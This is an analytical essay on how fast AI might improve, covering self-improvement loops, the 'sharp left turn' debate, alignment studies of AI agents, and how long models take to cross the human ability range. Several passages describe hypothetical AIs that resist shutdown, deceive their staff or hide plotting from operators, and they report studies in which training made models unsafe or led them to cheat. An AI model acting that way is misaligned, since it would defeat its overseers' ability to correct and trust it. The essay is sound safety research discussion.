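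The share of code that AI writes can mislead for the same reason. If researchers spend a third of their time writing code, and AI does all of it instantly, they finish their work 1.5 times as fast. They still spend the rest of their time choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the result is no guide to their effect in 2026, but it is a good reason to prefer measured speed-ups to users' own estimates.

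A loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating without more people, money or chips from outside. Past progress doesn't establish this, because companies have been adding all three. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold every year between 2010 and 2024. When a new model is much better than the last, the improvement comes partly from AI's own work, partly from human researchers and partly from a larger budget. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's Law still rose 18-fold, so there is reason to be careful not to overestimate AI's share.

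Better measurements may not settle the question quickly. Ord points out that whether growth would reach infinity in a finite time depends on the whole future curve, so a few months of data can't confirm it or rule it out. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be faster than exponential, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. The answer also depends on the scale used. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which AI fails half the time. It could become infinite while the AI still lacked abilities that the tasks didn't test. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for later training by reward on tasks that a computer can check.

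The companies' work resembles Good's original idea, and Shulman's version of it, more than the seed AI of 2008. AI does a growing part of the research, but each new model still depends on large data centres, months of work and people who decide what to build. This evidence makes it more likely that AI will speed up its own development, but it does not make a timescale of "weeks or hours" more likely unless AI also finds a way to improve itself greatly without a long training run.

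A slower loop could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, Ord thinks safety research and society's ability to respond would probably fall behind. Faster progress would also make a short lead more valuable. If AI doubles in ability every three months, a company that is four months ahead has an AI about 2.5 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's AI 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times.

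## The sharp left turn as a generality threshold

Soares came to believe that an AI could overtake humanity before it does much to improve itself, so something other than self-rewriting has to explain the jump. His explanation is a generality threshold, a level of general problem-solving skill past which an AI's abilities extend to many domains its developers never trained it for. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) used the name "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's capabilities generalize widely, meaning they keep working in situations unlike those in training, but its alignment does not.

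### How the argument runs

AI companies train their systems on many different tasks, but nearly all the tasks reward accurate beliefs and plans that work. Soares therefore expects training to push AIs towards the same general skill, whatever the tasks are. He compares this skill to a well that a system slides into once it gets close enough. The AI can then use the skill far outside its training, much as people reached the Moon although natural selection never favoured good rocket engineers. He expects some team's AI to master physics, bioengineering and psychology this way, until it can threaten the whole world more or less on its own.

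The same skill can serve almost any goal, so learning it does not give an AI the goal its developers intended. Learning it may even undo some of their work. An AI that accepts shutdown out of habit may realize that the habit makes its goals harder to achieve, since staying switched on helps with nearly any goal.

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs takes the sharp left turn. It has learned not to talk itself into thinking that bad situations are unlikely, and it still applies that lesson in new domains. But the training that made it accept shutdown stops working,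 and it starts to deceive the staff when deception is useful.

The two lessons fare differently because, as Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives an example of each. Suppose a flaw in training leaves a model with a hunch that answers to logarithm problems start with the digit 2. If the model relies on the hunch while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation will go wrong. The model can then trace the error to the hunch and stop trusting it, without help from its trainers.

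Suppose that training meant to teach a model niceness also rewarded flattery, and the model ended up wanting people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but no failed calculation will show that it is a mistake. Whether the model keeps the desire depends on what else it wants. The essay grants that an AI could want to have the values its trainers intended, which would give it a reason to correct the rest. But the trainers would first have to instil that desire strongly enough for it to win out, and Yudkowsky's 2001 goal system had the same gap.

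This difference between beliefs and goals is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it does not require a threshold. A model could correct its mistaken beliefs and keep its unwanted goals while improving slowly over many years. The difference is a reason to expect alignment to generalize less far than capability, but not to expect a sudden break between them. Soares relies mainly on evolution to argue that the break would be sudden.

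### The evolution analogy

Soares borrows Yudkowsky's example of natural selection, which favoured reproduction but did not make it people's goal. He adds that our ape ancestors could not have had that goal, because they could not reason about descendants. Humans can, and could in principle have started eating only to have more children, but they kept eating for pleasure. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace enjoying a good meal with a calculation about reproduction.

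He also thinks the human case shows a jump in capability. With their machines, people can fly far faster and higher than any other animal, and carry far more cargo. He uses this to argue against those who expect a larger organisation, such as a government, to have a slightly worse AI that could keep the leading one in check. Other apes were only slightly worse than the first humans by many measures, but did not keep humans in check.

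*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) summarises a reply from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who deny that alignment failed in the human case. People have not gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through the universe, so the outcome arguably matches much of what natural selection selected for.

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks nobody can settle this, and replaces natural selection with a fictional designer called Ev. She builds the first people 100,000 years ago, gives them a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, tests them in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on what she had wanted, but she would certainly be surprised. Byrnes expects AIs that can invent new technology to surprise their developers in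 a similar way. His conclusion is weaker than Soares's, because a surprise need not be a disaster, but it is easier to defend.

### Where Yudkowsky placed the threshold

In conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, Yudkowsky had said roughly where the threshold lies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, compared the threshold in Yudkowsky's view to the edge of a pit, and wrote that an AI close enough to the edge is bound to improve in a catastrophic way. Yudkowsky agreed that this was very probable for an AI that became capable enough, unless someone had first made it willing to accept correction. He thought the necessary capability was only a little above the human level, and possibly below it.

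Yudkowsky's example was a von Neumann who could run some chains of thought at high speed, access his own source code, and try out changed copies of himself. Yudkowsky thought this von Neumann could very likely climb to superintelligence. People noticeably less clever might manage it too, as might an AI that was in some sense dumber than a human but made of parts that were easier to test separately. Yudkowsky was confident only that an AI well above von Neumann's level would be past the threshold, and he was less sure the further below that level an AI was.

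Yudkowsky also distinguished the edge from what he called a slide, in which an AI improves a great deal simply because its developers use more computing power or train it for longer. His model predicted that a long enough slide would end in a fall, but it did not strongly predict how fast the slide would go. He admitted that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a sign that events could be more extreme than he had been willing to predict with confidence.

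MIRI's two leading thinkers, Yudkowsky and Soares, agreed that there was a threshold but described it differently. In 2021 Yudkowsky still largely placed it at the point where an AI becomes able to improve itself. A year later, Soares wrote that he was "not talking about recursive self-improvement", which he considered only one way to take a sharp left turn. He pointed out that humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own minds.

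### What Soares kept from FOOM

Soon after the argument appeared, four researchers, most of them at DeepMind, separated it into three main claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

1. An AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains. Two optional additions make this more dangerous: abilities in different domains may all improve at the same time, and they may do so in an abrupt transition.
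2. Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition.
3. People will be unable to step in, either because they notice too late or because they cannot solve the problem in the time they have.

All three claims were also part of FOOM. Yudkowsky had expected an AI's abilities to jump in many fields at once, and as early as 2001 he warned against safety measures that only work on an AI of limited intelligence. Soares also kept a form of locality, since he expects one team's AI to threaten the world nearly by itself.

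Soares dropped the explanation that relied on an AI rewriting its own program, which made the argument fit trained networks much better. He also dropped the timescale, saying only that the turn will come "at some point", where Yudkowsky had said "weeks or hours". This made the argument harder to check, because it is compatible with a turn that takes two years, which might be long enough for people to step in.

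Krakovna and colleagues also proposed ways a sudden change could happen without an AI rewriting itself. An AI might improve steadily at many skills, all held back by one it lacked, and then acquire that skill. It might learn enough about its own situation to plan around its training. Or it might keep notes, which its developers' training would not affect, until it had accumulated enough knowledge to reason in new ways. Each is plausible, but it is unclear how large the change would be. Acquiring a missing skill, for example, could bring a small improvement or an enormous one.

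One of the four later added that the more widely accepted view of AI risk relies on the first and third claims, but needs only a weaker version of the second and none of the optional additions. In the weaker version, some safety technique stops working on more powerful systems, for instance because it fails to detect deceptive reasoning. Someone could therefore reject the sharp left turn and still expect an AI that people cannot control.

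### Pope on why humans jumped

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human ability rose sharply, but gives an explanation that he thinks does not apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which natural selection changes very slowly. Humans overcame this limit when they began to use culture to pass on what they had learned.

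Pope roughly estimates the size of this effect. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of natural selection. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The sudden change came from removing a huge source of waste and did not require human brains to become suddenly better at thinking.

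He sees no waste on that scale in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas natural selection in effect ran billions of steps of learning and then lost the results. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but because each uses several times as much computing power as the last, reusing the old work would not help very much.

In a follow-up post, Soares explains the human jump in a way that is surprisingly close to Pope's. He writes that people's sudden gains in technology accumulated in their culture, not their genes, and he expects an AI's gains to come largely from outside its training as well. He uses this to answer an objection he attributes to the researcher Vivek Hebbar, while warning that he may have summarised it poorly. The objection is that if developers can judge results well, each step of training should make the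 AI a little more capable and a little better aligned, so capability and alignment should improve together. Soares replies that this works only for gains that come from training.

They therefore agree about what happened to humans, but disagree about whether AIs have a similar source of rapid progress. Current models have a version of the animals' problem. A model that works something out during a long task usually loses it when the task ends, unless it has saved notes or its developers train the next model on a record of the task. A better way to keep such lessons could speed up AI progress a good deal. But AI companies do not use a billion times as much computing power to run their models as to train them, so Pope has good reason to expect a much smaller jump than the human one.

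Pope does think a fast takeoff could happen in other ways. AIs might do more and more of the research that improves AI, or they might collect and refine their own training data. He considers the second riskier because repeated rounds could shift a model's values away from human ones. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and easier to prepare for because developers can already experiment with both on current models.

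### Millidge on judging and doing

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and small children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

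Some of Millidge's evidence comes from how companies train language models. They often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's ratings to score another model's answers. He notes that the reward model can be a small addition to a much larger network and still work well, which suggests that judging answers is easier than producing them. A model that judges outcomes can also be cautious and treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas an AI that is trying to achieve something difficult has to take risks in the right places. And since people write about their values constantly, a model that learns from their writing picks up those values with almost no extra effort.

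This is good evidence that an advanced AI would understand what people want, but much weaker evidence that it would want the same things. Soares had already said he did not doubt that it would understand. He expected models to answer moral questions about as well as other questions, and thought people who found this reassuring had misunderstood the problem.

Millidge's argument applies more directly to an AI that has to submit its plans to a separate judge. If the judge recognises bad outcomes in new situations, it can block plans it could never have come up with. But Millidge concedes that a reward model has errors, and that a more powerful AI might find them if its developers trained it to score as highly as possible. He also says he does not completely understand how training would instil values in an agent. His argument makes Soares's conclusion less likely, because developers can at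 least describe the right goal to a model that understands it. But it does not explain how the model would come to pursue that goal.

### Byrnes's partial reconciliation

Byrnes thinks the optimists imagine an AI that works closely with people, while the pessimists imagine one that makes discoveries by itself for a long time.

Byrnes begins with the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though nobody has given them any new information. He says that to do this, they have to be able to come up with ideas, select the ones that make sense, and keep building on those. Software can do the selecting in chess or formal proofs, but not in business or moral philosophy, where people have to judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

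Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on how well people and language models pass ideas on. His main reply is that selecting ideas and accumulating them matter as much. The language models of early 2025 could tell a plausible idea from a silly one, but he thinks they could add little of what they worked out to a permanent store of knowledge. An AI that could accumulate knowledge this way in every field would keep giving itself new options that its developers had not trained it to choose among.

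Millidge's argument works fairly well as long as people take part in each step. Byrnes opposes making a super-plague even though he does not know how to make one, and people can similarly give an AI opinions about many things that nobody can do yet. When the AI makes a discovery that raises a new question, they can tell it what they think. If the AI works alone, its ideas and options may change many times before anyone checks whether it still has the same motives. Byrnes expects companies to build AIs that work alone because they will be more useful. He is mostly pessimistic about the result, though he thinks the question is open.

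The reconciliation is partial because it does not settle how fast the change would happen. Byrnes would bet against a single training run that changes everything, and suggests a transition of perhaps a couple of years. One reader replied that if each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find and fix what goes wrong each time. Byrnes answered that he means a different kind of improvement from the gains developers get with larger models. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

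His answer shows that an AI could improve greatly without a new design, but not that it would improve too fast to monitor. Humans needed most of those 100,000 years. If an AI's knowledge grew over months, its developers could test it every week, provided they knew what to test for and were willing to stop it.

### What would count as a test

Soares anticipated the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong. He said that some evidence would not change his mind, including models doing well on moral questions. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change it, and so might seeing AIs pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he did not specify those levels and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them, so nobody else can tell whether the models of the following four years have passed one. He admitted it was inconvenient that people who doubted him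 would probably keep doubting until it was too late.

The difficulty is that both sides expect most models to behave well before the turn. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that someone thinks a sharp left turn is as likely as not. They expect a given model to behave well in tests with 90% probability if a turn is coming, and 95% if it is not. If the model behaves well, the probability of a turn becomes

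0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.486, or about 49%.

If it behaves badly, the probability becomes

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.667, or about 67%.

Good behaviour lowers the estimate only slightly, while bad behaviour raises it a lot. Anyone who counts failures as evidence for Soares must also count successes as evidence against him, and the small reductions add up. Ten good results in a row would lower the probability to about 37% if they were independent. In practice they would not be, because companies train their models in similar ways and a flaw in the tests could hide the same problem in all of them.

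In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky thought that an AI might at first plot openly against its operators because it had not yet realised that it should hide its plans. He expected that when the visible plotting later stopped, the operators would conclude that their latest safety training had worked. If he is right, bad behaviour that disappears as models improve could mean that developers have fixed it or that the models have learned to conceal it. To tell the difference, researchers need evidence from inside the network, or situations that the model does not recognise as tests.

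Pope suggested an experiment that researchers could do straight away. They can apply any alignment technique and any technique for improving capability to the same model, and measure whether the second makes the first less effective. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, which makes 88 pairs. He expected some interference, which ordinary engineering should be able to fix, but nothing catastrophic in any pair. The experiment tests his own view fairly but is only a limited test of Soares's, because the advances on the list were modest ones, such as a way to store numbers in less memory during training.

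Testing Byrnes's version would require an AI that keeps what it learns. Researchers could let one work alone for an hour, a week and several months, and check each time how it behaves in situations that are new to it. If its behavior got steadily worse as its abilities grew, that would support the claim that goals drift when nobody corrects them. If it still behaved well after teaching itself to do things that its developers could not, that would be strong evidence against Soares's argument.

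### Alignment in agents

The closest evidence so far comes from AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Developers first taught language models to behave well mostly in conversation, and then gave them web browsers, code and longer tasks. If alignment generalizes well, models that behave well in conversation should also behave well as agents.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that good behaviour will generalize. Researchers often assess a model by asking it what it would do in some situation, but the paper argues that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model does. The same problem affects alignment training that concentrates on bare models in short exchanges. Such training does little to shape how a model behaves late in a long task, so good behaviour there depends on the model generalizing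 correctly. This argument is about what developers haven't measured, so it would apply even if no agent had yet misbehaved.

In a more direct experiment, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) examined instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models that were then trained with reinforcement learning to use a search tool. Under one condition, this training reduced the safety of the models' search queries by up to 68.6%. The models produced sequences of unsafe searches, along with the reasoning behind them.

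This is close to the experiment that Pope proposed. The interference was larger than one would expect from his forecast, but Yang and colleagues were able to repair it, as he had predicted. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that controlled how safe the queries were, and saw that training had gradually pushed it in the harmful direction. When they added a penalty for moving that way, the models became as safe as they had been before the search training, and were just as accurate. The repair needed no extra training data.

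In June 2026, OpenAI researchers published the best evidence for optimism, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They wrote descriptions of fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into realistic conversations in twelve fields. They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One got only the usual reinforcement learning, and the other had 5% of it replaced with these conversations.

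They compared the models on 53 evaluations that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3. It also became less deceptive when it used tools, although the new conversations had not trained it in tool use.

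In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, which can lead a model to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%, a large gain, though the final score is still low.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether a model that does well on one alignment evaluation tends to do well on others. If so, there may be a general tendency to behave well, which Soares argues is missing. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with about 15% to 21% for shuffled data. This is evidence of a shared tendency, but one far weaker than the pull towards general skill that Soares describes.

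An optimist can point out that a small amount of training in one field improved behavior in many others, and that the damage from search training was easy to repair once researchers looked for it. Neither result would be likely if alignment were only a set of separate habits that fail outside the situations that produced them.

The same experiments can also support a pessimistic view. Ordinary training for a useful skill unintentionally made models less safe, and the repair depended on researchers who knew what had gone wrong. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a model trained to write insecure code can become deceptive in unrelated situations. Values may therefore spread widely, but so can flaws, and just as easily. Their main results come from benchmarks, which give a model little chance to accumulate discoveries and reconsider its aims over weeks of unsupervised work.

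The experiments count against the view that alignment training teaches only narrow habits, so the early part of OpenMind's story is less likely to end as Soares expects. They are much weaker evidence about the AI that Byrnes describes. In the follow-up post, Soares granted that alignment and capability are fairly tightly coupled in present systems, but predicted that they would decouple later. Until researchers can study an AI that keeps learning by itself, he can accept nearly every good result and still expect a sharp left turn.

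## The narrow human range after years of near-human models

If AIs far surpass people soon after they pass a threshold near the human level, they should spend little time near that level. Yudkowsky expected this in 2008, when he published a chart that places the least and most capable people almost side by side. Commercial models have since spent years somewhere between those two points, and he has admitted that he underestimated how long AIs would remain in that range.

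### The chart and its two readings

Yudkowsky published the chart in *My Childhood Role Model* on 23 May 2008, according to *seq rerun my childhood role model*, a later LessWrong discussion of the post. He first drew the scale of intelligence as it appears in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then drew the scale he thought mattered for AI, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left and the line continuing far to the right.

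In 2006, Yudkowsky showed this diagram to Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and was one of his childhood heroes. Hofstadter thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end for things like a brain the size of Jupiter.

The chart has no units, and people have concluded from it both that there is a great deal of room above Einstein and that AI will get from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. Neither conclusion implies the other. AI could take fifty years to cross the human range and still have most of the scale ahead of it, or it could cross in a week and stop just above Einstein. In the post, Yudkowsky argued mainly for the room above Einstein and gave no crossing time. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, separates the two claims and notes that people sometimes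 infer that crossing the range would take little development work.

Even a narrow range does not guarantee a quick crossing, because the time also depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose AI took 75 years to reach the village idiot, and the gap from there to Einstein is a fraction *w* of the distance already covered. At a constant speed, the crossing takes

75 × *w* years.

If *w* is 7%, the crossing would take a little over five years. For AI to cross in one week at the same speed, the range would have to be about 1/3,900 of the distance AI had already covered. A forecast of weeks therefore requires a large acceleration as well as a narrow range. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to supply the acceleration, but long training runs make that harder.

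### The argument from similar brains

Yudkowsky placed the village idiot and Einstein so close together because their brains have nearly the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had at most some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky called "engine tweaks". He thought the village idiot's brain differed far more from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's. If only minor changes separate the two people, developers who can build an AI as capable as the village idiot should soon be able to build one as capable as Einstein.

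A commenter on the original post noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared brain parts would place mice close to Einstein in intelligence too. The argument for a narrow human range has to rely instead on how closely people are related to one another, which is a better reason to think their brains are built alike.

In AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this makes it easy to get from one level of human ability to another. The cleverest people may have better copies of a design that everyone shares. Grace compares this to a yard of rocket cars, some of which barely move because they are broken. A mechanic could repair one in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car is just as slow might be centuries away from building a rocket car.

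*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, recounts her biological explanation, which is mutational load. Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations, so people with the same basic brain design can differ a lot in performance, even if the design itself would be hard to improve.

This is a good objection. It removes the main reason to expect a fast crossing based on the chart alone, but it doesn't show that AI must cross the range slowly.

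Today's AI models provide a partial test of the argument from similar brains. In a 2025 discussion, one LessWrong reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that the best models share most of their architecture and training with those a tier or two below. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 might therefore resemble the village idiot and Einstein, with small adjustments making a large difference in ability. This supports the first half of the argument but not the second, because AI companies needed years of experiments and ever larger budgets to find the adjustments that worked.

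### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky first acknowledged a problem in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview released in April, a few weeks after GPT-4. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the steady progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 made him expect a more gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky said he had come to expect "a bit more" that AIs would stay near the human level, and that GPT-4 was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured.

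He thought this had been a predictable mistake. An AI has to gain its abilities in some order, but one with all of them is much easier to imagine than one with only some, so he had not thought enough about the second kind. Still, when Patel asked how his model of intelligence had changed, he answered "Very little", and when asked how long AIs would stay at roughly human level, he shrugged.

Yudkowsky went further in 2025, after a user of X called the chart "completely wrong". He agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had clearly bet against him, and that he had won. He argued that the distance had come to less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

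Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started a discussion of this reply on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart Yudkowsky and his colleagues' most obvious mistake about AI, and he thought they had never publicly reckoned with it. Another reader was puzzled, because the chart was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and nothing had refuted that. Shlegeris apologised for being sloppy, but Yudkowsky told him he had nothing to take back, because the mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and the space above Einstein had not been in question.

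This is one of the clearest retractions by any of the original proponents, because in the exchange Yudkowsky identified the claim, said it was wrong, and confirmed which reading of it he meant. He still asserts that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, and no AI has yet tested that.

The figure of 7%, which works out at just over five years, is harder to assess. Yudkowsky gave no starting date, but GPT-3 came out in 2020, five years before his reply, so he may have been counting from there. Five years is a small part of the history of AI, but the distance looks much longer when measured in computing power. At the growth rate that Epoch AI estimated, the computing power used to train leading models grows by a factor of 1,000 to 3,000 in five years.

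Yudkowsky also didn't identify the bet. He may have meant a disagreement with Paul Christiano from late 2021 about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%, and language models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but on those numbers the result was only about twice as likely on his view as on Christiano's. The result also shows that AI got good at competition mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show how long AI takes to cross the whole human range.

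A former MIRI employee who joined the discussion remembered the old claim as far stronger than anything Yudkowsky was now defending. In this person's account, AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of FOOM, which used the phrase "weeks or hours", supports that memory, although he always allowed that progress beforehand might be slow.

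### Crossing times before language models

Evidence against a quick crossing existed well before GPT-4. AI Impacts (2020) listed how long AI had taken to cross the human range in five areas.

| Area | Start and end of the range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
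| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Grace had published some of these figures by 2017, when *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* called her evidence "overall very convincing" and tried to reconcile it with the chart. In 2025, Shlegeris wrote that the mistake had been getting more obvious for eight years, or since about 2017.

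The table covers few areas, and its ranges are not strictly comparable. ImageNet has the shortest time, but trained and untrained people probably differ much less at sorting photographs than a world champion and a beginner do at chess. Most of the game programs were specialised, so their history might be a poor guide to an AI that learns many things at once. Still, if a narrow human range were enough to guarantee that AI would cross it in weeks, that should have happened in at least one of these areas.

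Go also shows that the time it takes to cross the human range depends on whether we count the research or only the final training run. Programmers took over thirty years to get from a program that played like a beginner to one that beat everyone. Once they knew how, AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole range in three days of training. In the seed-AI picture, the two times would have been nearly the same, because the AI would do its own research as it improved. In deep learning, the research has still taken far longer than a single training run.

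### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

Mathematics has the clearest record since GPT-4. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American competition for secondary-school students in which leaving every answer blank earns 37.5. The same model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admissions test, which is higher than most test-takers score.

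The first gold-medal performances at the Olympiad came 28 months later, in July 2025. That month, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

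The jump from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months resembles the sudden crossing on the chart partly because percentages on one test exaggerate how suddenly ability changes. If the problems are all of similar difficulty, a model slightly too weak for them will solve almost none, and a somewhat stronger one will solve most. The longer record is more informative. Models took three and a half years to go from scoring below a blank sheet to earning nearly full marks on problems written to challenge specialists.

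Models have also begun to produce new mathematics. In one number theory paper, GPT-5.4 Pro, running autonomously, generated the initial proof of the first theorem, though people wrote and checked the final version. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

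This is much closer to Einstein's work than answering set problems is, but Einstein also worked out which questions about space and time were worth asking. Proving a theorem that someone else has stated does not test that ability.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon measures a different ability, finishing long tasks. The first four figures below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026). The last two come from *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026).

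| Model | Date | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its values for recent models downward by up to 20%, so the January figures are a little too high. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test the newest models properly.

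The horizon grew about 17-fold in the first 23 months and at least 16-fold in the next 13. Progress sped up as models approached a full day's work, but each step still took months. The measure also doesn't fit the chart well. Given a few weeks, a mediocre programmer can often finish a project that would take an expert two days. A model with a short horizon may fail at the same project however long it runs, even if it knows far more than the programmer.

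A model that succeeds at tasks with a clear goal may also lack good judgement on tasks without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they suggest that a model can be much better than an ordinary engineer at building an experiment and still be worse than a good researcher at deciding what the experiment should show.

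### Why the crossing took years

One explanation from the LessWrong discussion is that language models learn by imitation. Developers can easily collect a huge amount of text by people of ordinary ability, but they have far less by geniuses, and it rarely records how the geniuses thought. A single training run can therefore take a network from random weights to roughly human ability in months, but people then have to find each further improvement themselves. The commenter who proposed this thought that Yudkowsky held a similar view, and that the old forecast had failed mainly because it did not account for the peculiarities of imitation.

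Another participant objected that nothing had slowed down, noting that METR's time horizons had risen at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. Later figures strengthen this objection. The commenter replied that the relevant comparison is between a fast training run and the years of research between models.

Both points can be true. Imitation explains why models reached near-human level so abruptly and why the next stage needed new methods. But there was no general slowdown on METR's measure. Mathematics improved especially fast, probably because developers can reward a model for a correct answer without giving it a genius's solution to imitate.

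Another commenter thought that models make up for limited intelligence with vast knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. People need far fewer examples than models do to learn something new. A person improves much more than a program does from a thousand games of chess or Go. If performance rises only slowly as knowledge grows, a model that relies on knowledge will cross the human range slowly, even if a small difference between brains separates an ordinary person from a genius.

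A third participant doubted the comparison. Researchers have had little reason to make game programs learn from few games, because the programs can easily play more games against themselves. By this participant's rough figures, game-playing networks are about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally learn from fewer examples. Knowledge and intelligence may also be hard to separate, since knowing many ways to attack problems is a large part of being good at solving them. The FrontierMath results fit either view, because a model could not have memorised answers to unpublished problems but could have learned the methods from published work.

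Others think the human range was wide all along. *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in many mental tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best. A commenter under the LessWrong post of the same title replied that on abilities with an absolute scale, such as running speed, nearly everyone falls within a factor of two or three. That range is very narrow compared with the distance from a virus to a superintelligence.

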